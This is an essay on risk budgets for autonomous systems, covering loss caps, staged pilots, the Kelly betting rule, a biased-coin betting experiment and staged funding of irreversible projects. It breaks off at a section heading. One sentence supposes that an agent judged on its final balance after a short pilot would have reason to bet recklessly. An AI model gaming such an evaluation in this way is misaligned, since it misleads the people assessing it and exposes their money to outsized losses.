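# Capping losses and keeping the upside: risk budgets for experimental autonomous systems

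## What a risk budget is and what it trades off

A risk budget is the total loss a designer allows a system to cause over a stated period, together with the rule for spending that allowance. Insurers, trading desks and engineers who run large websites have used versions of the idea for years. It now matters for learning systems too, because companies let them spend money, run equipment and deal with the public, and nobody can know beforehand whether a given system will be very valuable or just expensive. The designer has to decide how much the system may lose, how fast its reach may grow and what evidence would justify the next step. Tight limits keep failures small, but they can also stop a system that would have succeeded on a large scale, or keep it too small for that success to show.

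Website engineers already use a simple risk budget, called an error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google, describes a game service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If a million requests arrive in four weeks, the service may fail 1,000 of them. Developers release new code on the normal schedule while failures stay within that limit. If failures exceed it, the team halts every release except urgent and security fixes until the service is back on target. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to new code, so a team uses up its budget mainly by releasing code, and it can keep trying things while some budget remains. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own). The team would count bad decisions instead of failed requests,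 and widen or narrow an agent's autonomy according to how much of the budget remains. The paper's empirical studies survey failure reports, tools and existing deployments, so it is still unclear whether the rule works in practice.

### Exposure, pilots and residual loss

A loss cap is a limit meant to stop losses from passing a set amount. Exposure is the most a system could lose at a given moment through actions its designer has already allowed. Exposure can quickly exceed the cap. An agent with $100 in its account and no other powers has an exposure of $100. If its owner also lets it sign contracts, its exposure is whatever the contracts could cost, even if that is more than $100.

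A pilot is a low-stakes trial to learn whether a larger commitment is worthwhile. In one common form, which software engineers call a canary, a new version handles a small part of the traffic while the old one handles the rest. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a designer can limit to keep such a trial small, including the share of requests, the customers affected, the tools enabled, the number of tool calls and the resources consumed. If the trial goes badly, the operator restores the old version, but this does not undo an email that has been sent or a payment that has cleared.

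*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) defines residual loss as the loss that remains, over a chosen horizon, after all available compensation, recovery and revocation. A draft order that the buyer cancels leaves almost no residual loss. If the buyer pays $10,000 for goods and can resell them for $7,000, the residual loss is $3,000. For a signed long-term contract, it may be nearly the contract's whole value. For budgeting purposes, an action is irreversible when its residual loss is large compared with what was at stake.

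### Three kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a hard cap on total spending. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, sells wallets for AI agents. If the owner sets no limit, the default is 100 USDC a month. The period matters because a cap of $100 a month allows $1,200 a year. Circle checks only the requests that pass through it, so if the owner has already given another party an allowance to draw on the wallet, the cap doesn't apply when that party uses it.

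A cap on each action limits the size of that action but not the total. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, lets the owner of an agent's wallet set a maximum for each call to a paid service, and the agent cannot change it. This guards well against one absurd payment, but with a $20 cap, a thousand reasonable payments can still total $20,000. Coinbase adds a maximum per session for that reason, though the total then depends on how many sessions the owner opens. Circle requires four caps, per transaction, day, week and month, each no larger than the next.

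The remaining kind of risk budget caps the probability of a large loss, which suits activities where no practical limit could rule the loss out. The standard example is European insurance. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the rulebook of the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, requires insurers to hold capital equal to their value-at-risk at 99.5% confidence over one year. Value-at-risk is the loss that a firm will stay within at the stated confidence, so the capital should suffice in all but about one year in 200. The requirement does not depend on how large the loss is in that one year. For example, if two firms each had a 0.4% chance of a loss, €1 million for one and €1 billion for the other, and could lose nothing otherwise, both would have a value-at-risk of zero.

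### The designer's problem

Put formally, the designer chooses a sequence of exposures, one for each stage, so as to maximise the expected gain, subject to

P(total loss > B) ≤ δ

where B is the budget and δ (delta) the chance of overrunning it that the designer will tolerate. Setting δ to zero turns the condition into a hard cap. Each stage brings in money or loses it, and it also yields information, so the exposure at stage three can depend on what happened at stages one and two. That dependence is what separates the problem from an ordinary choice among gambles. (How much to stake when the same bet comes round repeatedly is the subject of the Kelly rule, and waiting for information before committing can have a value of its own.)

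Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, solve a version of this for software releases. They define loss as the total amount by which users do worse on the new version than they would have on the old one. Each user sees only one version at a time, so the algorithm estimates this loss by comparing groups. Before each stage, it estimates how much budget remains, then moves the largest group it can to the new version while keeping the chance of an overrun within that stage's share of δ. With δ at 5% and five equal stages, each stage gets a tolerance of about 1.02%. The release goes as fast as this constraint allows, which matters because users miss the benefits of a good feature while they wait for it.

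The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of outcomes behind it. Li and colleagues argue that averaging over many users makes the method robust even when individual outcomes are far from the bell curve it assumes. This is plausible for clicks and purchases, but much less plausible for fat-tailed losses, where rare extreme outcomes account for much of the total, because the early stages may well include none of those outcomes.

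Some designers prefer to weigh losses against gains rather than cap them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on AI agents in software development, proposes that the organisation maximise expected value minus weighted terms for computing cost, expected failure loss and human attention. With weights alone, a large enough expected gain could justify any loss, so the formula applies only within mandatory security and service constraints.

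One can measure how much useful work a tight limit prevents. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) prices each action of an agent against a safe default, such as drafting a refund for human approval, and deducts the price from a reserve. Chen then plots the share of requested authority that the agent receives at each reserve size. In all four test settings, a small reserve led to the refusal of nearly all risky actions. The reserve needed to grant half of the requested authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units across the settings, a factor of 22, so a budget that is ample for one job can be far too small for another.

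### A pilot with two ways to be wrong

Take a system that is good with probability 0.1. At full scale a good system would earn $1,000,000 and a bad one would lose $300,000. Launching at once is worth

0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.9 × $300,000 = −$170,000

on average, so a designer with no further information should leave it alone and take zero. A designer who could see the truth in advance would launch only the good systems, which is worth $100,000 on average. The gap between that ideal and the best choice available now is the expected value of perfect information, in the terms of Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, a guide for health economists. It puts a ceiling on what any trial could be worth.

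Now suppose a $10,000 pilot exists. It wrongly rejects 20% of good systems and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. A good system that passes turns up 8% of the time and contributes $80,000 to the average; a bad system that passes turns up 9% of the time and subtracts $27,000. The pilot's information is therefore worth $53,000, and after paying for the pilot the designer is $43,000 ahead. The remaining $57,000 of the ideal $100,000 goes in three places:

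- $20,000 to false negatives, the good systems that the pilot rejects (0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000,000);
- $27,000 to false positives, the bad systems that it passes (0.9 × 0.1 × $300,000);
- $10,000 to the pilot itself.

Slightly more than half of the 17% of systems that pass the pilot are bad, so a pass does not mean the danger is gone. Launching the systems that pass is still right, because the average result after a pass is a gain of about $312,000.

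Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, used the same model to study how firms screen projects. (They call rejecting a good project a Type I error and accepting a bad one a Type II error.) They compared organisations in which two reviewers must both approve a project with organisations in which either may approve it alone. Requiring both throws out more good projects, while letting either decide admits more bad ones. The comparison carries over to a second pilot, at the same price and with the same error rates, which the designer runs only when its result could change the decision:

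| Plan | Average result | Chance that a good system launches | Chance that a bad system launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | −$170,000 | 10% | 90% |
| One pilot | +$43,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Two pilots, both must pass | +$49,600 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| Two pilots, either may pass | +$26,400 | 9.6% | 17.1% |

The stricter screen does better here because bad systems are so common. A designer who tolerates at most a 5% chance of losing more than $100,000 can accept the plan that requires both pilots to pass, but not the one that goes to a full launch after a single pilot. These figures assume that errors in the two pilots are independent. Two short trials in the same quiet neighbourhood would probably miss the same problems, so the second would add little.

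The ranking also depends on the size of the upside. If a good system would earn more than about $11.65 million, with everything else unchanged, launching at once would earn more on average than running the single pilot first, provided that the designer can survive a 90% chance of losing $300,000. The pilot's $10,000 price plus the gains lost on the 20% of good systems it rejects would exceed the losses it prevents by stopping bad launches. When the upside is this large, false negatives are the more expensive error, and they are harder to notice because a rejected system leaves no record of what it would have earned.

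### A cap that never rises

The $43,000 depends on the designer being free to launch at full scale after a pass. Suppose instead that a permanent cap limits total losses to $60,000, and that gains and losses both grow in proportion to scale. The pilot uses $10,000 of the cap. The other $50,000 covers a launch at one-sixth of full scale, where acting on the pilot's result is worth about $8,800, less than the pilot cost. The plan loses about $1,200 on average, so the designer would do better to abandon it. The plan breaks even at a permanent cap of roughly $66,600, which allows a launch at about 19% of full scale. If the cap stays at the $10,000 the pilot needs, the pilot's result cannot change any decision and the money is wasted.

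The remedy is staged exposure, in which passing one stage unlocks a larger stake at the next. A designer can limit the first stage, a pilot, to $10,000 and agree beforehand that a pass raises the limit on the whole venture to $310,000. The small early limit then sacrifices little upside unless the pilot wrongly fails a good system.

Venture capital depends on this right to continue. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives the example of a $110 project with a 1% chance of paying $10,000. The project loses $10 on average, yet a test that could raise the odds to 10% is worth up to $89, as long as somebody will fund the project afterwards. The paper also examines American startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the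 gross return (partly an estimate, since many sale prices are missing). Investors could not pick the winners at the start either. At one successful firm, the partners' initial scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns. Investors therefore put in a little at first and much more where the early signs are good. An investor who could not add money later would hold only a small share of each company, including the few very successful ones.

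### Whose loss the cap counts

These calculations treat the whole loss as the designer's own. Often part of it falls on customers, bystanders or creditors, and then whoever sets the cap may choose one that doesn't suit the others who bear the loss. Shavell (1986) gave the classic analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because a court can collect no more than that. Such people take up too many risky activities and take too little care in them. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

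If the $300,000 loss in the worked example falls on outsiders, and the firm that runs the system owns only $30,000, launching at once brings the firm an average gain of $73,000 and leaves outsiders with an average uncompensated loss of $243,000. Running the pilot first would bring the firm only about $68,000, so it skips the pilot and launches a system that is worth −$170,000 when everyone's gains and losses are counted. The firm could still truthfully report a hard cap of $30,000 on its own losses.

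Compulsory insurance is one way to make the firm account for losses it would otherwise ignore. Voluntary insurance may not achieve this, because most of the premium would pay for harm the firm would otherwise never have to cover. Insurance works best where the insurer can observe precautions and set the premium accordingly. An insurer who can verify that the firm ran a pilot and acted on the result can make the pilot worth running. If the insurer cannot check, Shavell's analysis suggests that cover may further weaken the firm's reasons for care.

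## Sizing repeated bets: the Kelly rule and a biased-coin experiment

The launch in the worked example happens once, but many autonomous systems make a long run of smaller bets. A program that trades shares or buys advertising stakes some of its money, and the result determines how much it has to stake next time. Because the results compound, staking too much each time can lead to ruin even when every bet is favourable. The Kelly rule is the standard way to decide how much to stake on each bet.

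### Deriving the rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. With a perfect wire, the gambler would bet everything on every game and double the money each time. Kelly's wire is noisy, so each tip is right only with probability p. Betting everything would still give the highest average wealth, but the gambler would lose it all on the first wrong tip, which is certain to come in a long enough run.

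Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth on each game, at even money. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, in any order, a starting sum V₀ has become

V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L

In a long run, wins settle near a share p of all bets. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of bets gives the growth rate per bet:

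g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It is zero when p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), which simplifies to f = 2p − 1. This is the maximum because the curve bends downwards throughout. The best stake is therefore 20% of current wealth for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and zero for a fair coin.

When a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the same calculation gives f = p − (1 − p)/b. In the earlier example, the possible gain was $1,000,000 and the possible loss $300,000, so b is 3.33. A system that has passed its pilot has a 47% chance of being good, so the stake is about 31% of wealth. A firm that expected a long series of such opportunities would therefore want about $960,000 in capital before risking $300,000 on one of them.

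For the same average return, the Kelly rule sets a smaller stake on a long shot than on a likelier win. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) compares bets that all return $1.14 on average per dollar staked. If the bet wins 57% of the time at even money, the Kelly stake is 14% of wealth. If it wins 19% of the time at five to one, the stake is 2.8%. Ziemba also cites a lottery strategy with an average profit of 82.7% on each ticket, nearly all of it from rare top prizes. Under the Kelly rule, someone with $10 million should buy 65 one-dollar tickets. A system whose value lies mostly in a rare, very large success therefore gets a small stake even when its average return is excellent, because the money has to last through the losing streak.

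### How overbetting loses a favourable game

The table applies the growth formula to the 60% coin, starting with $25 and betting 300 times.

| Stake | Growth per bet | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $2,280 | $9,500 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.002 | $12 | $266 billion |

A typical run of five flips, with three heads and two tails, shows why this happens. A 20% stake multiplies wealth by 1.2³ × 0.8², a gain of about 10.6%. A 40% stake multiplies it by 1.4³ × 0.6², a loss of about 1.2%. The odds are the same, but at 40% each loss is so large that the usual number of wins no longer makes up for it. Mean wealth still grows rapidly because a few extremely lucky runs end with enormous sums.

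For this coin, growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%, slightly less than twice the Kelly stake. Thorp (2006) explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that wealth eventually passes any given level if stakes stay below such a threshold, but falls towards zero with probability one if they stay above it.

All of this assumes that the bettor reinvests winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected value. An agent is in much the same position if its owner refills a fixed allowance every month and withdraws the profits. The allowance is then the loss cap, and staking a fraction of it only gives up expected gain.

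### Drawdowns and fractional Kelly

Growing fastest in the long run does not prevent alarming falls on the way. Thorp estimates how likely they are with a continuous approximation, which treats wealth as moving in many tiny steps with no jumps. If the gambler stakes a fraction c of the Kelly amount, the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of starting wealth is

x^(2/c − 1)

At full Kelly (c = 1), the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting money is x, so there is a 50% chance of losing half the money at some point and a 10% chance of losing nine-tenths. At half Kelly (c = ½), the chance is x³, which lowers those figures to 12.5% and 0.1%. Growth relative to the maximum is c(2 − c), so half Kelly keeps three-quarters of the growth rate. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors strongly prefer this trade of slower growth for lower risk.

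Half Kelly lowers the growth rate modestly, but over hundreds of bets this compounds and removes most of the rare, very large gains. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, starting from $1,000 and repeated 1,000 times. Full Kelly ended with more than 100 times the starting money in 166 runs, and half Kelly did so in just one. The median fell much less, from $17,269 with full Kelly to $8,043 with half Kelly. Half Kelly also reduced losses. Its worst run ended with $145, compared with $18 for full Kelly, and 46 of its runs failed to finish ahead, compared with 130.

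It can take a very long time to tell full Kelly from half Kelly by their results. With a coin that wins 51% of the time, Thorp's figures imply that full Kelly has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of half Kelly after 10,000 bets. A firm could run a trading system for years and learn little about whether its stakes were the right size.

Scaling every stake down by the same factor is a crude way to control drawdowns. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, put the limit into the optimisation. The designer chooses a floor α, such as 70% of starting wealth, and a tolerance β, such as 10%, then maximises growth while keeping the chance of ever falling below the floor under β. This is the designer's problem from the previous section, with the budget stated as a share of starting wealth and no end date. It is hard to solve directly, so they substitute a stricter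 condition that a computer can handle easily:

E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = log β / log α

R is the factor by which one round of betting multiplies wealth. Raising R to a negative power gives bad rounds extra weight, and a stricter limit increases λ, which gives them more. Any stakes that satisfy the condition keep the drawdown risk below β. For a floor of 70% and a tolerance of 10%, λ is about 6.46. The same stakes also keep the chance of ever losing half the money below 0.5^6.46, or about 1.1%.

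For the 60% coin, the condition becomes 0.6(1 + f)^(−λ) + 0.4(1 − f)^(−λ) ≤ 1. With λ at 6.46, the largest stake allowed is about 5.4% of wealth. This limit gives a nine-in-ten chance of never being down by more than 30%, but it cuts growth by more than half, from 0.020 to 0.009 per bet.

With a single win-or-lose bet, the method picks a fraction of the Kelly stake. With several bets, it can do better than fractional Kelly because it can move money away from those that cause the worst rounds. Busseti and colleagues tested it on 19 risky bets plus cash. Under full Kelly, wealth grew at 0.062 per round but fell below 70% of its starting value in about 40% of simulations. At a drawdown risk of roughly 10%, wealth grew at 0.047 under their method and about 0.035 under fractional Kelly. In another test, with a continuous range of returns, fractional Kelly did essentially as well. Both methods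 need the true odds and assume that each round is independent of the last.

### Sixty-one people and a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people size bets when they know the odds. They gave each of 61 people $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. They could bet any part of their balance on either side and would keep their final balance, up to a cap of $250. They learned the amount of the cap only when they placed a bet that could take them to it.

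By the end, 28% of the players had gone bust, defined as finishing with less than $2, and 21% had reached the maximum, defined as $200 or more. The average payout was $91. Eighteen players bet their entire balance on a single flip. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. The average stake was 15% of the balance, but players swung between betting too little and betting far too much. Several doubled up after losses. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, and two of those did poorly.

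Haghani and Dewey calculate that a player who steadily staked 10% to 20% of their money would reach the maximum about 95% of the time. That assumes 300 flips, but the group made 7,253 in total, or about 119 each (some stopped early after going bust or reaching the maximum). *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, which solves the game exactly by computer, also simulates shorter runs. Staking 20% for 119 flips yields about $185 on average, twice what the players earned, so lack of time explains only part of the shortfall.

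The cap on winnings changes the best strategy, because money above $250 is worth nothing to the player. The solution works backwards from the last flip. If V(w, n) is the expected payout with w dollars in hand and n flips left, the best bet x is the one that achieves

V(w, n) = max over x of [0.6 V(w + x, n − 1) + 0.4 V(w − x, n − 1)]

where V never exceeds 250. With 300 flips, the best play averages $246.61, and the best fixed stake is about 12%, well below Kelly's 20%. There is plenty of time to reach the maximum, so growing faster adds little and the player does better to avoid going bust. A short game calls for the opposite. With three flips left and $25 in hand, the maximum is out of reach, and the player who wants the highest expected payout should bet everything each time. Over 23 flips, the best play averages about $94, compared with $59 for 20% stakes.

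An agent built to maximise its expected balance at the end of a short pilot would have reason to bet recklessly, even if it would bet cautiously over a longer run. People who judge the system by its final balance would see this recklessness if they also tracked the size of its bets.

Viswanathan (2016) showed in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* that staking more than 20% of the game balance can be rational for a player with other wealth. If the game had no maximum, a player with $1,000 at home, $25 in the game and one flip left would have a Kelly stake of 20% of $1,025, or $205, so betting the whole $25 would be reasonable. Likewise, a company that gives an agent $10,000 from a much larger treasury would bet too little if it applied the Kelly fraction to the $10,000 alone, provided that it is willing to lose the whole sum.

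Several systems that draw on the same money can stake too much in total. For two identical 60% coins that always land the same way, Thorp's formula halves the stake on each to 10%. If the coins land independently, the stake on each can be about 19%. Ten copies of a trading model that make the same trades amount to one bet, so their combined stake should be no larger than a single copy's.

### Samuelson's objection

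The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the Kelly rule optimises for the wrong goal. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, concedes that the Kelly bettor will almost surely finish ahead of him in a long enough game, but argues that not everyone has this goal. People differ in how much they dislike losses and value gains. Economists describe these preferences with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of final wealth. The Kelly stake maximises expected utility only if that function is logarithmic.

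Ziemba describes an example from Samuelson's letters in which an investment turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. An investor with logarithmic utility bets half of current wealth each round, which is the Kelly stake. Harriet, whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, bets two-ninths. Tom, whose utility is the square root of wealth, bets everything, although the growth rate at that stake is zero.

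A longer game is no reason for any of them to change their stake. For Harriet, one round at the Kelly stake is worth no more than keeping the cash, while one round at her own stake is worth as much as a certain gain of 11%. If she follows the Kelly rule for ten rounds, she gives up 65% of the value her own policy has to her, and the loss grows with more rounds.

Ziemba accepts the mathematics but replies that nobody who understands the rule claims it is best for every utility function or guarantees a good result. His own $18 run shows that a bad result is possible. He also relays a defence from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. With probability one, there comes a time after which the Kelly investor stays ahead of anyone who keeps to a portfolio with lower expected growth, and Markowitz thinks it is fair to call that doing better in the long run. For people who value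 the growth rate they achieve rather than their final wealth, the Kelly rule is the right one in the limit.

Samuelson has the stronger argument about what people ought to want, and growth alone can't settle how much risk a designer should accept. But the case for the Kelly rule still gives a useful upper limit on the stake. Betting more than the Kelly stake raises volatility and lowers long-run growth, so a designer needs a special reason to do it, such as a short deadline or ample money elsewhere. Below that limit, the choice depends on how much the designer minds a drawdown.

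### When the edge is unknown

The players in the experiment knew the odds, but the owner of a new trading model has only an estimate. If it is too high, the owner can stake so much that capital stops growing. Suppose the owner believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time and stakes 20%, but the true figure is 55%. The right stake was 10%, and growth at 20% is very slightly negative. Half Kelly would have given the right stake. Thorp finds the same pattern in the continuous approximation, where a true edge of half the estimate means that capital stops growing at full Kelly and that one and a half times Kelly leads to ruin.

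Uncertainty about a coin's bias raises the risk of large losses along the way, though it doesn't by itself lower the stake that maximises average growth. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, the average is 60% and the growth formula still gives a 20% stake. At that stake, the chance of ever being down by half rises from 50% with a known 60% coin to about 63%. At a 10% stake, it roughly doubles, from 12.5% to about 27%. A designer with a fixed drawdown limit must therefore stake less when the edge is uncertain, even if the estimate is right on average.

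Estimates of an edge are usually biased. Thorp lists reasons why they tend to be too high in markets. A strategy picked for its past results owes some of those results to luck, and successful methods attract competitors who shrink the profits. Estimates for a system that has just passed a pilot also tend to be too high, because lucky systems are more likely to pass. When Thorp tested a sports-betting system with $50,000 in 1994, he deliberately used low estimates of its edge, and it made $123,000 in 101 days of betting.

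Learning the edge can cost little when bets are small, frequent and quickly settled. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* includes a version where the player starts with only a rough guess at the coin's bias and updates it after each flip. Over 300 flips, a player who does this optimally earns about $1 less on average than one who knows the true odds from the start. The early bets are small anyway, so the player learns the odds before much money is at stake.

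Rare losses are much harder to learn about. *On Kelly Betting (2017)* considers an investment that gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05. The true Kelly stake is two-thirds of wealth, which still has an expected maximum drawdown of about 90%. The continuous approximation, which ignores jumps, gives a stake of 100% and leads to almost certain ruin. To keep the expected maximum drawdown to 20%, the stake would have to be only about a tenth of wealth. Borrowing increases the loss from a jump. When the S&P 500 fell 23% in a day in October 1987, an investor holding two dollars in shares for every dollar of their own would have lost 46%. Language models that trade with leverage face the same danger.

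A pilot of 20 rounds has about a 36% chance of never producing the 95% loss. It would then record 20 gains of 15%, and a designer who applied the Kelly formula to those results would stake everything.

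## Investments that cannot be undone: when to wait and when to try

The Kelly rule suits bets that recur often and settle quickly. A company that builds a factory or signs a ten-year contract makes one choice, recovers little if that choice was wrong, and may not learn whether it was for years. It has to decide when to commit as well as how much, because it may know more next year.

### The cost of giving up a later choice

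Economists first worked this problem out for wilderness land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or later but can never restore it, and who doesn't know how much people will come to value it. A planner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily, because that comparison leaves out the chance to decide again after learning more. Developing now gives up that chance, and the loss equals the value of the information the planner can no longer use. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made a similar argument about irreplaceable assets. Both arguments hold even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

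The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the future is uncertain and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting.

Suppose a project costs 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) and will prove to be worth either 200 or 30, with equal chance. Committing now is worth

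0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 30 − 100 = 15

on average. If the company waits a year and the answer becomes known, it builds only the good project, which is worth 0.5 × (200 − 100) = 50. The difference of 35 comes entirely from avoiding a one-in-two chance of losing 70.

The size of the good outcome doesn't affect that difference. If success were worth 2,000, committing now would average 915 and waiting 950, still a difference of 35. But delay usually loses some of the gain, and the same percentage loss matters more when the payoff is large. In the original example, waiting is better unless delay destroys 70% of the gain. With the larger payoff, a 4% loss is enough to make committing now better.

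### When only action brings information

Waiting is useful when the missing information will become available whether or not anyone invests, as next year's copper price will. Nobody can learn how customers will treat a new kind of service just by waiting, because it has no customers until somebody offers it.

If nothing becomes known until someone acts, waiting a year leaves the company with the same even odds and average of 15, minus the cost of the delay. Now suppose a pilot costs 10 and, unlike the error-prone pilot in the earlier example, always reveals the answer. Running it first is worth 50 − 10 = 40.

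As in the earlier example, a pilot can be worthwhile even when committing at once would lose money on average. If p is the chance that the project is good, committing at once is worth 170p − 70 on average, and running the pilot first is worth 100p − 10. Committing at once therefore loses money on average when p is below about 41%, but running the pilot first makes money on average whenever p is above 10%. When p is above about 86%, the company should skip the pilot and commit at once.

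The pilot's result is also useful to anyone else considering the same project. If two companies in separate markets face this choice, the one that runs the pilot makes 40 on average and the one that watches makes 50. Each would rather the other went first, so perhaps neither does. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, consider this the only truly convincing argument for subsidising liquid fuel made from coal. The first plant would show the whole industry what the fuel costs, but its owner would earn only a fraction of the resulting profits.

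### Funding a project in stages

A single test rarely resolves all the uncertainty about a project. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, model a project as a series of stages. The sponsor pays for each stage when it begins, receives nothing until the last one is finished, and can stop at any point. Each stage reduces uncertainty about the final benefit and raises or lowers the estimate of it.

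Weitzman and his co-authors illustrate the idea with two stages. The first costs K₁ and moves the expected reward R up or down by σ₁, with equal chance. The second costs K₂ and moves it by σ₂. A sponsor who has to commit to both stages at the outset should do so only if R is greater than K₁ + K₂. A sponsor who can stop after a bad first stage should start if

R + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂

Suppose a project has an expected reward of 50 and two stages that cost 10 and 60. The first stage's result raises or lowers the expected reward by 60, and the second's by 20. If the sponsor commits to both stages at the start, the project loses 20 on average, and 100 if both go badly. If the sponsor can stop after the first stage, it initially pays only 10. Half the time the first result is bad, and the sponsor stops with a loss of 10. Otherwise the expected reward rises to 110, and the sponsor pays another 60 to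 finish. The staged plan gains 15 on average and cannot lose more than 10.

Half of all such projects end with 10 spent and no return. Weitzman and colleagues warn against calling that money wasted, because the chance to stop early is what made the project worth starting.

Greater uncertainty about the first stage raises the value of this project. If the first-stage swing were 30, the staged plan would just break even, and if it were 120, the plan would be worth 45, although the average reward is 50 in every case. The value rises because the sponsor keeps the gain from a good surprise and, by stopping, avoids most of the loss from a bad one. This works only if the surprise comes before most of the spending and the sponsor is really free to stop. The second-stage swing of 20 adds nothing, because the sponsor learns of it only after paying for everything and it is too small to make the finished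 project worth refusing. Roberts and Weitzman show that uncertainty that research cannot remove also has no effect on the decision of a sponsor who cares only about the average result.

For a project with many small stages, they derive a general rule. The sponsor should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, σ²)

Here C is the expected cost of finishing, μ is the current estimate of the final benefit, and σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how far off it may be. The right-hand side is the average of a bell-curve variable centred on zero, counting only the values above μ. Weitzman and colleagues admit that the formula has no simple intuition. The table shows its results for a project that would cost another 100 to finish.

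| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

In the last row, the sponsor should continue even if the finished project would on average do harm worth 100, before counting the cost of the research. The sponsor would stop the project before accepting such a result.

A long shot of this kind has to keep improving to justify more funding. In the model, uncertainty shrinks in step with the remaining cost, so the cutoff moves towards zero as the project advances. Suppose the standard deviation is 200 and the expected benefit is −60. The project starts because −60 is above the cutoff of −104. Halfway through, the cutoff has risen to −52, so if the estimate is still −60, the sponsor should stop, even though nothing has gone wrong. When there is little uncertainty, the cutoff falls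 as the project advances, and a project that only meets expectations can continue to the end.

When the sponsor can choose the order of the stages, the tests that remove the most uncertainty per dollar should come first. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a new aircraft, where wind-tunnel tests on small models resolve a great deal of uncertainty for a small part of the total cost.

They also distinguish the stages a project must complete from those that are optional. A company has to build an engine before it can sell it, but an oil company can drill without a seismic survey, and a firm can launch a product without market research. Most pilots of autonomous systems are optional, so the sponsor needs two cutoffs, like the 10% and 86% in the earlier example, one for abandoning the project and one for launching at full scale. The sponsor should keep testing while the estimate lies between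 them. Testing is most useful when launching and abandoning look equally good.

The model is least reliable for projects that depend on a sudden breakthrough, because it assumes that small amounts of information change beliefs only a little, which leads to a bell curve of possible benefits. Roberts and Weitzman suggest calling breakthrough projects "Eureka" projects, but they don't solve the problem for them. A sponsor who applied the halfway test to such a project could stop it shortly before the discovery that would have repaid all the spending.

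Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to a real decision, using data from mid-1980, when Washington was debating a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. They estimated that $10 billion in subsidies would pay for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process. Building these plants would remove uncertainty about the fuel's cost equal to a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. If the results were good, an industry producing a million barrels a day could follow. Under the rule, the programme was worth starting if the fuel was expected to cost no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil. If the whole programme had been a single irrevocable commitment, it would have been worth starting only if the fuel was expected to cost at least about $2.50 a barrel less than oil.

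Much of that tolerance comes from frequent review. If the government could reconsider only once, after spending the whole $10 billion, the same figures would give a cutoff of about $3.35. A sponsor who wants to fund long shots therefore needs real stopping points. Weitzman and colleagues suspect that three or four are nearly as good as continuous review.

Their estimate of the actual gap was $14, so the programme failed even this generous test unless oil became more expensive. If the price of the coal used as raw material rose along with oil and other costs stayed the same, the real oil price would have had to grow by just over 1.5% a year for the programme to pass. They thought this plausible and favoured starting. The decision therefore depended on a forecast of oil prices, which a demonstration plant could not have improved.

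### Investment as an option

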